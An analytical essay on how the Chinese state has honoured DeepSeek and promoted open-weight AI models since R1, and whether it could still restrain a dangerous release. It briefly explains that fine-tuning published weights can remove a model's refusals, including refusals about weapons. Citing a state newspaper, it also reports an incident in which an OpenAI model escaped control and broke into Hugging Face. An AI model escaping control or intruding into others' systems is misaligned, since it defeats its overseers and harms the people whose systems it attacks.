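# Chinese state endorsement of open-weight model releases after DeepSeek-R1

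## What a weight release is and who in Beijing decides about it

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small AI company in Hangzhou, published a language model called R1 and let anyone download it. China's leaders have since endorsed such releases by honouring the company, writing open source into national policy and urging other countries to share AI. They have also warned that AI could escape human control and said they intend to prevent this. These positions may conflict, because nobody can recall a model once its files are public. If a later Chinese model could help someone cause a catastrophe, could a government that has spent years promoting publication still prevent its release?

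Endorsement here means any state act that honours, recommends, adopts or gives legal preference to open-weight models. Restraint means a decision to delay, limit or stop a release because of the harm it could do.

### Weights, hosted services and open source

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a fixed pattern of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The developer sets the weights by having the model predict each next fragment in an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights slightly after each error to improve the prediction.

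*Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 Stanford brief on Chinese models by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, reports that R1 has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are used to process any one fragment of text. DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, lists the weights as eight-bit numbers, or one byte each. They therefore take up about 670 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive, even though R1 is a large model.

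In an open-weight release, the developer publishes that file for anyone to download, use and modify. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. With a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and customers send their questions through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can read those questions, replace the model at any time or close an account. It can also put guardrails around the model, meaning filters that screen questions and answers and monitors that look for misuse.

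DeepSeek did both things at once, announcing the published weights, the website and the API in the same note (DeepSeek, 2025). The distinction has since entered Chinese policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said in October 2026 that using a Chinese model through an API, website or app would fall outside proposed export controls, while transferring the technology or deploying it on servers overseas could fall inside them.

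Many in the field call a model fully open source only if its developers share the training data and code as well as the weights, which few do. According to the *DeepSeek R1* entry in the OSAI Index, a catalogue that grades models on openness, R1's training data is proprietary, and DeepSeek has disclosed little about it beyond its size (14.8 trillion tokens, or text fragments) and its languages (Chinese and English). Outsiders can run and alter R1, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from.

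Chinese officials use "open source" more loosely. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces their stock phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed. The phrase now refers to open weights, but it still includes shared software and technology generally. When officials praise open source, they are therefore not always praising the publication of the most capable models' weights.

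### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can delete its own download page, but not the copies already on other people's machines. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that once users have modified the files and passed them along, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. No central record exists, and when Meinhardt and colleagues tried to measure adoption, they found that download counts and lists of derivative models give only a partial picture.

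A government can block domestic access to sites that host model weights. China restricted access to Hugging Face in October 2023, according to the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Such a block inconveniences Chinese developers but doesn't remove copies already abroad.

People in the Chinese system understand this. Cheung and Wang report that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the same worry in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. The Ministry of Commerce's October announcement of a draft export control list, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), is also consistent with this understanding, since it leaves out any technology already made public through open-sourcing or academic papers.

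Guardrails that run on the provider's servers are not included when someone downloads the weights. Developers also train models to decline certain requests, and those refusals are part of the weights. Webster notes that Chinese models have a degree of political discipline built in this way. But a user who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples that the user chooses. Fine-tuning can teach a model medical vocabulary, and it can also teach the model to stop refusing. Meinhardt and colleagues cite several investigations in which people removed political censorship fairly easily. Refusals to help with weapons are stored in the same weights and can be removed in the same way.

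A model's abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on its outputs instead of copying its weights. In its release note, DeepSeek invited people to distill R1, and it supplied six distilled models of its own. These are smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. They imitate R1's reasoning and cost far less to run. Anyone trying to withdraw R1 would also have to find the models distilled from it.

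Once a model's weights are published, hardware is the only physical limit on using them. According to Webster, the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of machines to run at full capacity. An engineer at Zhipu, a Beijing developer, told Cheung and Wang in an interview that publishing the weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use such a model on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has the power, already has better models. The engineer's employer publishes weights and so has a stake in this view, but it is a reasonable view of how much damage a release might do in its first months. It doesn't make a release reversible, though, because a copy remains usable for as long as someone keeps it, and its owner may find or rent the machines later.

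### DeepSeek-R1 and the surprise it caused

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, an English rendering of the company's Chinese announcement, confirms that DeepSeek released the model and its weights simultaneously, with no trial period behind an API. The weights came under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute them. Less than four weeks earlier, DeepSeek had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its previous model, V3.

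Abroad, the first effect was a fall in share prices. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, lost nearly 17% of its value in a day, the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call". The US had restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022, and the success of ChatGPT a month later had persuaded many people in both countries that Chinese developers were well behind. DeepSeek had not featured in the wider American debate, though specialists had been following it for some time.

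Chinese leaders seem to have been surprised too. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described them in July 2025 as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success" and newly confident as a result. Webster thinks many officials had "probably" overestimated the gap with the United States. These are outsiders' tentative inferences, but they fit what is known of DeepSeek's origins. The company grew out of a hedge fund, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it had little or no direct state support. If that is right, R1 was the company's own decision, and the state endorsed a success it had not planned.

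### Who can decide

China has no single national law on AI, though the government has promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (November 2026). Authority over a weight release is therefore divided among bodies that mostly got their powers for other purposes.

The Communist Party has authority over them all. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy, Matt Sheehan places real political power in the Party's commissions and in the Party committees inside state organisations, whatever the formal chart looks like. He warns that outsiders see the internal politics poorly, and calls parts of the guide informed speculation. The top leadership sets direction and gives approval, but it seldom writes detailed rules and may not need them. Webster has no doubt that the government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights "whether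 through legal or other means", and recent history supports this. During the campaign against technology companies that began in 2020, the authorities halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. After R1, provincial officials reportedly began to screen DeepSeek's prospective investors, and some of its staff reportedly surrendered their passports.

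The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large development plans, including the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. It uses these plans to tell ministries and local governments what to promote. The bodies one level below the State Council issue the binding rules.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters most here. It regulates the internet and doubles as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which gives it close access to the top leadership. Under 2023 rules, public chatbots and their underlying models must pass a review before launch, an arrangement MERICS calls a de facto licensing regime. The CAC therefore already has the register, testing procedure and practice of refusing approval that it would need to restrict releases. However, its tests grew out of a concern with political content.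 In the past two years or so it has widened them towards cyberattacks and AI agents, and in 2025 two of its subordinate bodies published a risk framework that covers loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Another difficulty is that the 2023 rules govern generative AI services, so the CAC has clear authority over chatbots but less clear authority over a company that only uploads a model's weights.

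The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls. Under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, it works with other departments to draw up the lists of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. A ministry spokesperson said one purpose of the latest draft of these lists was to prevent loss of control and improper spread (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). MOFCOM has also used less formal means, calling in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

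The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has a vaguer role that may prove just as important. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. The leadership never announced this publicly, and Sheehan cannot say how well the coordination works. The NDRC tends to promote growth and safety together. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, its official Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and continued encouragement for open development, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

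The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) does much of the technical work. It co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, and institutes under it write standards and carry out testing and certification. Its own role is to get AI into industry, and it is listed first among the agencies behind the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. It could tell the leadership that a model was dangerous, but a ban would be unlikely to come from MIIT.

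### Three powers of restraint

When people talk about Beijing "holding back" a model, they may mean recalling weights a company has already published, stopping the next release, or persuading other countries to hold back their own models. State endorsement may affect each differently.

No one can recall a model's weights once they are released. Chinese authorities could punish the developer, order Chinese sites to delete the files and block foreign sites that host them, but copies abroad would still work. The US government has the same limitation, which no future law will remove.

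Officials keep full power to stop the next release until the weights are uploaded. They would have to learn of the danger before then, so somebody has to test the model while it is still private and report the results. They would also have to want to stop the release, even though companies and ministries have built plans around open models.

Persuasion matters because a Chinese ban would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing weights. Mistral in France publishes models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Chinese officials say they want common action. Wang said that no company, industry or country can solve AI safety alone, and proposed joint work on safety standards and risk warnings, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). China and the United States agreed in 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. Years of promoting open models might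 make other governments more receptive to Beijing in such talks, especially in developing countries that use the models, but might also make it awkward for Beijing to ask those countries to accept less openness.

The evidence is therefore relevant to the next release and to persuasion, and different kinds can settle different questions. Ceremonies show whom the leadership favours, but not what it would forbid. Policy texts show which aims the state publicly endorses, legal rules show what officials have the power to do, and tests of the models show how much danger there was to act on. The record of releases is harder to interpret. Webster infers from it that officials did not regard the open distribution of recent Chinese models as an unacceptable risk, but this does not establish what risk they would find unacceptable.

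## How officials and state media honoured DeepSeek

On the afternoon of 20 January 2025, a few hours after R1 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a meeting in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions on his draft government work report. The report sets out the government's plans for the year and goes to the legislature in March. Nine people spoke, according to Geopolitechs, and Liang was the only one from a company that builds large language models. The others included two bankers, two robotics experts, the deputy director of a hospital and a world champion gymnast.

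State television listed Liang among the speakers but did not report what he said. The official English account, CGTN's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), does not name the guests or mention AI or open source. Li talked mainly about economic policy and described innovation as one source of growth.

Li's staff must have chosen the guests before R1 came out, so DeepSeek may not have taken Beijing wholly by surprise. Somebody in government already thought Liang worth hearing, perhaps because of DeepSeek's earlier models or because he had built one of China's largest quantitative hedge funds. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* took the invitation to mean that policymakers at the highest level had noticed the company. That seems right, but the meeting is not evidence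 of much more. A year later the head of MiniMax became only the second guest from an AI company at the premier's symposium, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

### Xi's symposium of 17 February 2025

Four weeks after the premier's meeting, Liang attended a higher-level one in Beijing, where Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs together with Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Wang Huning presided. All four leaders sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025) is the government's short notice of the event. Six entrepreneurs spoke before Xi, according to Mo's China Daily report, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025): Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD, Liu Yonghao of the agriculture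 group New Hope, Yu Renrong of the chip company Will Semiconductor, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, and Lei Jun of Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars.

Liang was not among the six who spoke, and the main state outlets, Xinhua and CCTV, named only some of the people present. Yuyuantantian, a media arm of the state-owned China Media Group, confirmed his attendance in a post on the social network Weibo, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Footage showed him in the front row, near the founders of Alibaba and Tencent. State media were evidently happy for people to know that he had come. Little can be inferred from his silence, since he avoids publicity and rarely gives interviews.

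The guest list is the best evidence that the meeting endorsed open weights, but it is weak evidence. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, counted 31 entrepreneurs, many of them founders of semiconductor, AI, new energy and robotics companies. Five of the six speakers came from such "hard tech" companies, and nobody came from property development. RIETI concluded from Liang's attendance that the government had made AI a core part of national strategy. But it said he was invited because DeepSeek had cut the cost of building language models and helped China rely less on foreign technology, and a company could do both while keeping its weights secret. The list also included a dairy company, a pig producer and a cybersecurity firm, which have no obvious connection to publishing models.

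The readout doesn't support the open-weights interpretation. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* includes an English translation of the official release, and the newsletter Sinocism is the credited source of a bilingual text. Neither the English nor the Chinese mentions AI, open source or DeepSeek. Xi talked about expensive loans, unpaid bills, arbitrary fines and inspections, and fair access to markets. He also asked companies to innovate, obey the law and be patriotic. His call for technological innovation and "new productive forces" was a natural place to mention AI, but either he didn't or the official writers left it out.

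The readout does support the view that the meeting was an attempt to restore confidence among private firms after the campaign against technology companies that began in 2020. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, had largely kept out of sight since officials halted Ant Group's listing that November, and his attendance attracted the most attention. Gordon (2025), in *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*, reported that analysts called the meeting a "symbolic" end to the crackdown, though officials had in practice stopped it years earlier. The economy was weak, and President Trump had just put a 10% tariff on Chinese goods. On the same day, the legislature's leaders scheduled another review of a draft law to promote the private economy, and the Supreme People's Court published six cases in which courts had protected companies' reputations. None of this was specific to AI. One guest, the founder of the satellite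 company GalaxySpace, told Yicai that he had more confidence in private companies' future (*China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years*).

The comparison with earlier meetings points the same way, with one difference. In November 2018 ten entrepreneurs spoke, and Xi told private business owners that they were "our own people" and promised tax cuts and easier credit. By 2025 the share of technology entrepreneurs had grown, according to Zhang Jun, an economist at China Galaxy Securities whom Yicai quoted. So the meeting did show which private companies the leadership now valued most. (Yicai calls it the first such symposium since 2018. Geopolitechs also counts one in July 2020, at which executives of state firms and foreign investors spoke alongside private entrepreneurs.)

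After the earlier meetings, officials cut taxes in 2019, but they also stopped Ant's listing less than four months after Xi had urged entrepreneurs in July 2020 to be confident. A seat at one of these symposiums therefore doesn't protect a company if the leadership later decides that its business is dangerous.

### Praise for openness itself

The clearest official praise for DeepSeek's openness came two weeks later, at the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. On 4 March its spokesman, Lou Qinjian, answered a question about Chinese AI by calling the young team's work "commendable". He said DeepSeek "adheres to an open-source approach" and so contributes "Chinese wisdom to the world", in the translation that The Standard published. *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach* (Fan, 2025) reports that in the same remarks Lou said AI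 brings unknown risks and the government takes preventing them seriously. He did not ask whether open release might add to those risks, but he objected to other countries' "overstretching the concept of national security". His main concern therefore seems to have been foreign restrictions on Chinese technology.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi was less specific on 7 March. He put DeepSeek at the end of a list of national achievements that began with the atomic bomb, missiles and satellites, according to China's Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi on scientific and technological innovation* (2025). "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough," he said, and added that all countries should share in science and technology. Pride in an invention does not imply a promise to give it away, since the list also includes missiles, whose designs China does not publish.

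That month the planning agency's chairman, Zheng Shanjie, also announced a venture fund meant to raise $138 billion over 20 years for advanced technology, including AI, as Nover reported for GZERO Media. The fund was for the whole sector and did not require recipients to publish anything. State media emphasised openness more. In *China's AI+ era*, written for the state broadcaster CGTN, Zhao (2025) said that companies like DeepSeek were "democratizing access to transformative tools".

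By 2026 some of the praise was explicitly for open weights. In March the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) quoted an expert surnamed Wang, who argued that opening a large model means more than sharing ordinary code. Code mainly takes a programmer's effort, Wang said, whereas a developer that opens a large model may already have spent huge sums on computing and electricity. Wang saw China's open-weight releases as helping to define how AI would develop. This argument is about generosity and leadership, and it omits another difference between models and ordinary code, which is that a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous in anyone's hands.

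*No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide*, published by the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* on 14 August 2026, opposed proposals in Washington to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Chen Chunyou and Hu Dingkun cited figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, showing that Chinese open models accounted for more than 30% of US companies' weekly usage there between February and July, with a peak of 46%. They also argued that open models make people safer, citing an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped control and broke into Hugging Face, which fought it off with the help of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. They wrote that American companies restrict the use of their closed models for cyber defence.

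That is a fair argument that open models help defenders, though they help attackers in the same way. Chen and Hu concluded that the US should regulate its own companies' closed models, but did not consider whether a Chinese open model might need restricting too.

Over eighteen months, the praise shifted from a successful company to the practice of publishing weights, while its sources became less senior, going from the premier and Xi to a legislative spokesman and then to newspaper writers. An English-language article against American restrictions is also weak evidence of what Beijing would allow at home, because its argument is consistent with Chinese export controls, which MOFCOM was publicly drafting two months later.

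### Government bodies and state firms install the models

Public institutions also endorsed DeepSeek by using it. In early February 2025, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, made R1 available to more than 20,000 civil servants on its government network, according to Shenzhen Government Online. On 9 February Suzhou's government announced that its public computing platform offered R1 and V3, as Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) reported. Users could fine-tune V3 on their own data. Shenzhen opened R1 services to all its agencies in mid-February, and on 18 February another of its districts, Futian, introduced 70 DeepSeek-powered "AI employees".

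*PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding that 72 provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek by early March. Beijing's city government started on 4 March with an assistant that helps businesses register and fill in forms. Guiyang used the technology for a chatbot, a public hotline and an emergency dispatch system that can suggest first aid. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a list from the city of Xiamen of over 100 possible government uses of AI. A few entries recommended DeepSeek by name, and several entries on the list, mostly from district governments, were for surveillance.

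State-owned companies acted just as quickly. The chemicals group Sinochem announced on 13 February that it had adopted DeepSeek, and by 24 February more than 20 firms owned by the central government had connected DeepSeek to their operations, according to Global Times' *China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation* (2025). These firms included the nuclear power company CGN and the carmaker Dongfeng. Li (2025) reported in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* that Sinopec, PetroChina and four other energy companies had finished "private deployments", meaning they had built DeepSeek's models into their own systems.

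Open weights made much of this possible. Trivium China explains in *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) that before R1, the best language models were either under foreign control or closed, which made them risky or expensive for state bodies. With R1, an oil company could use a leading model on confidential data without sending any of it to DeepSeek.

Local officials and managers seem to have hurried to adopt DeepSeek to show enthusiasm for something the leadership had visibly favoured, with some encouragement from above. TRT World's *China adopts DeepSeek artificial intelligence in local governments, ports* (2025) relayed local reports on 20 February that China had asked local officials to use DeepSeek when making decisions. The body that supervises central state firms met on 19 February and told them to give AI priority in their five-year plans, but Sinochem and others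 had adopted DeepSeek before then. Thome found in late March that the central government had still not announced whether it would use DeepSeek itself.

Adoption probably gives these institutions more of an interest in getting good models cheaply than in seeing them published worldwide. If officials judged a later model too dangerous to publish, DeepSeek could still install it privately for Sinopec or the Shenzhen government. Foreign users would lose access, as would the many Chinese companies and researchers without such an arrangement with DeepSeek.

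### Travel limits and other controls

In March 2025, while local governments were installing R1, The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development. According to NDTV's account of the report, the government had also taken a direct role in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek. It was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered the passport rule, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported around the same time that officials were warning leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs against visiting the US. The officials feared that travellers might leak secrets, that American companies might buy valuable technology, or that the US might detain executives as leverage.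 Liang had turned down an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*.

The limits had spread by May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that important AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the story. This was not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether every restricted person's family was covered. These reports rest on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the May report, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba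 and DeepSeek* (2026). Still, several outlets have described similar measures over eighteen months, so the general picture is probably right.

Some of the rules are public. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Newtalk calls it the legal basis for the wider limits, but its wording fits them poorly, because a researcher's spouse does not break export rules by wanting to go on holiday. Separate rules on outbound investment, in force since July, restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

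DeepSeek's small staff, about 130 people in early 2025, have much of the knowledge needed to build R1's successor, and a rival could hire them. Officials might well choose to give away a model but hold on to its makers' passports if they wanted the prestige and wide use that come with open models and also wanted to keep China's lead in making them.

The reported motives for the travel limits are fears of leaks, foreign takeovers and the loss of talent. Nobody quoted in these accounts mentions the risk that a published model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The limits are therefore good evidence that Beijing will control a company it has honoured, but only weak evidence that it would do so for safety reasons. Data security may be another motive. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot had passed users' queries to the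 American model Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

The state has also bought a small stake in DeepSeek. The company raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round in June 2026. The national AI fund put in 1 billion yuan, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported that the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, while other outside investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages and received no votes. At a valuation above $50 billion, the fund's stake is roughly 0.3% of the company. That stake is far too small to outvote Liang on a release, though it may help officials learn of one before the weights are published.

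## What policy texts and speeches say about open source and about risk

The state's small stake in DeepSeek may help officials follow one company. They guide the industry as a whole through plans, annual reports and speeches, which have included the words "open source" since at least 2017. The drafters' intended meaning matters because a ban on publishing powerful weights would conflict with a call to publish the best models, but not with a call to share software tools.

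### Open source before large language models

The earliest of these texts is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in which the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. One of the plan's four basic principles is "open-source and open". It calls for companies, universities and research institutes to innovate jointly and share what they make, and for civilian industry and the armed forces to pass technology to each other. Much of this is sharing among Chinese institutions, which the state can promote while still keeping a technology from foreigners.

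The plan's list of projects indicates that the State Council wanted to open software platforms for AI and big data, cloud services, sensors and hardware. Large language models are not on the list, since they did not yet exist.

The requests became more specific in the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, the government's main statement of its economic and social goals. According to CSET's translation, the government would support open-source communities, improve the legal and intellectual property rules for open source, and encourage companies to open up their source code, hardware designs and application services, which they could do without publishing any model weights.

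Chinese writers often discussed open source as a problem of dependence on the United States. China Policy, a research firm, cites two examples. In 2019 the reporter Zhao Guangli warned in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, that Meta and Google had built the two dominant toolkits for making AI models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and so held the power to set the rules. In 2021 Wang Xiaodong of the National Information Centre argued that sanctions could cut off Chinese developers overnight from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, because it belongs to Microsoft and falls under American law. PyTorch and TensorFlow still account for about 64% of usage among Chinese developers, against roughly 11% each for the alternatives from Baidu and Huawei.

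Before R1, officials promoted open source mostly to secure a supply of software that no foreign government could interrupt. They still have that aim, and it doesn't require anyone to publish a frontier model.

### How the wording changed after R1

The AI paragraph of the 2025 government work report, as translated in Geopolitechs' *Technology Policy in China's Government Work Report of the Two Sessions* (2025), doesn't mention open source. Premier Li Qiang, who delivered the report on 5 March, promised to support the wide use of large models and to develop AI phones, robots and smart vehicles. The government's short English summary, gov.cn's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025), has the same emphasis. R1 had come out six weeks before the speech, Liang Wenfeng had commented on the draft, and the legislature's spokesman had praised DeepSeek's openness the previous day. The drafters may have had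 too little time to react to R1, or they may have cared more about getting AI into factories than about how developers licensed it.

By July 2025 open source was part of China's diplomacy. On 26 July the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event that the Chinese government uses to present its views on AI, released a plan addressed to all countries. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Xinhua, opens by calling AI an international public good. It proposes cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms to host them, and the sharing of technical documents. It also calls for safety guidelines for these communities and limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources.

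The word "non-sensitive" matters because a government that later judged a model too dangerous to publish could call it sensitive without contradicting its own plan. The plan does not specify who decides what is sensitive, or by what test. At the same conference, Li Qiang supported open-source development and also said that countries must weigh AI's development against its security risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*.

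A month later the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which Synced (2025), a Chinese technology outlet, described as a blueprint for AI development through 2035. The State Council sought support for open-source AI communities that would gather and share models, tools and datasets, and it encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' records. It also wanted projects with international influence.

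This is a change from 2021, because models are now listed explicitly alongside tools and data. In practice, opening a model means publishing its weights. The State Council did not say which models to open, so its request would cover a small model for reading X-rays as well as a successor to R1. A ministry could meet the request with thousands of small models alone.

Open source entered the State Council's annual *Report on the Work of the Government* in March 2026, when Li Qiang promised to support open-source AI communities and build "a vibrant open-source ecosystem". He also credited Chinese models with leading the development of open-source AI worldwide, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.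 Here "open source" clearly includes open weights, since Li was talking about large models. He praised models that companies had already published, but did not promise that they would keep publishing equally high-ranking ones.

The legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 that same month, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. Open source gets much less space. In a passage on digital technology in industry, the drafters called for a stronger open-source ecosystem, and in one on international cooperation, they called for open-source technology systems and communities that are open to the world. The passage on improving AI models, where a commitment to open weights would most naturally belong, covers better architectures, more efficient training,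 AI agents and paths towards general-purpose AI, but not open source.

Between 2017 and 2026, officials extended the phrase "open source" from software to models and began using it in the government's most important documents. They continued to use the mild verbs "encourage," "support" and "promote."

### The advisers' reasons, and OpenAtom

Articles in *Qiushi* are a fair guide to which arguments the Party finds respectable. China Policy summarises three articles on open source published there after R1's release. In February 2025, Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote that DeepSeek had become popular because it was open source, which let other developers adapt its models to specialised purposes without paying the full cost of training one.

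That September, Gou Husheng, who chairs a state-owned engineering consultancy that evaluates major national projects, credited China's open-source models with breaking the monopoly of closed American systems. He also acknowledged that foreign AI toolkits had helped China get that far. He called control of core technology the "root" without which cooperation turns into dependence, but said a country that closed its doors would become a "technology island". In May 2026, *Qiushi*'s economics editors and the CCID Research Institute argued that open source lets many organisations produce more together by pooling their efforts and sharing the costs.

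These are good reasons for sharing models, but only Gou's argument about breaking an American monopoly depends on foreigners having access, and a cheap hosted service might serve that purpose too. A Chinese hospital could adapt a model under a domestic licence, and Chinese companies could split the cost of training one through a private consortium. Officials could therefore restrict the most capable weights and still keep many of the benefits these advisers describe.

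Gou also warned against both halting development out of fear and rushing it in pursuit of innovation. This advice is sensible but too general to help an official decide about a particular model.

Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute came closer to a usable rule in June 2025, when he proposed sorting open-source AI by risk and dividing responsibility among developers, platforms, deployers and users. He argued that regulators should generally treat open models more lightly than closed ones, because outside developers find flaws faster and safety research is easier to see. His preference for light rules is unsurprising, since he works for a company that publishes models. His argument about flaws is also stronger for software than for weights. When someone finds a bug in open-source code, the maintainers can publish a fix that most users will install, but a person who wants to misuse a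 model can keep the old weights.

The OpenAtom Foundation is the organisation meant to turn such ideas into practice. It is a nonprofit set up in June 2020 with the backing of MIIT, the industry ministry, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were among its founders. Xie Shaofeng, its chair since March 2026, spent two decades at MIIT. OpenAtom takes in software projects started by a single company, runs the communities around them and trains developers. Two of the best known are OpenHarmony, on which Huawei's phone operating system is built, and openEuler, an operating system that accounted for 57.3% of new server installations in China in 2025.

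China Policy argues convincingly that this matters because government offices and state firms don't like to rely on software that a single supplier controls. When Huawei hands a project to a foundation, buyers can treat it as shared infrastructure. OpenAtom also sits on the committees that write national standards, which help determine what state bodies can buy. It is part of the group drafting a standard for platforms that host open-source models.

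OpenAtom has no say over whether DeepSeek uploads its next model, and China Policy states explicitly that OpenAtom is not a regulator. It could still help one if the hosting standard came to require safety tests before a platform accepts a model, because Chinese sites would then have a routine way to refuse dangerous models. A developer could upload the weights to Hugging Face instead, unless the authorities separately forbade that. For now, OpenAtom's main effect on restraint is probably indirect. It gives MIIT, large companies and many developers a shared interest in keeping open source respectable, and an incentive to support limits on a few models if that would protect the rest.

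### Official warnings about risk

Officials have written about AI's risks for as long as they have promoted open source. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI and said China should be able to assess and control AI's security by 2025. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, another collection of specialists' views, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group recalls that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks or in a list of other topics. Lu thinks that while Chinese models lagged behind, decision makers considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and regulated applications instead.

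By April 2025, three months after R1, China's leaders were speaking more urgently about both the promise and the danger of AI. That month the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, held a study session on the technology. At these sessions an expert lectures and Xi then gives instructions. According to the official summary, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

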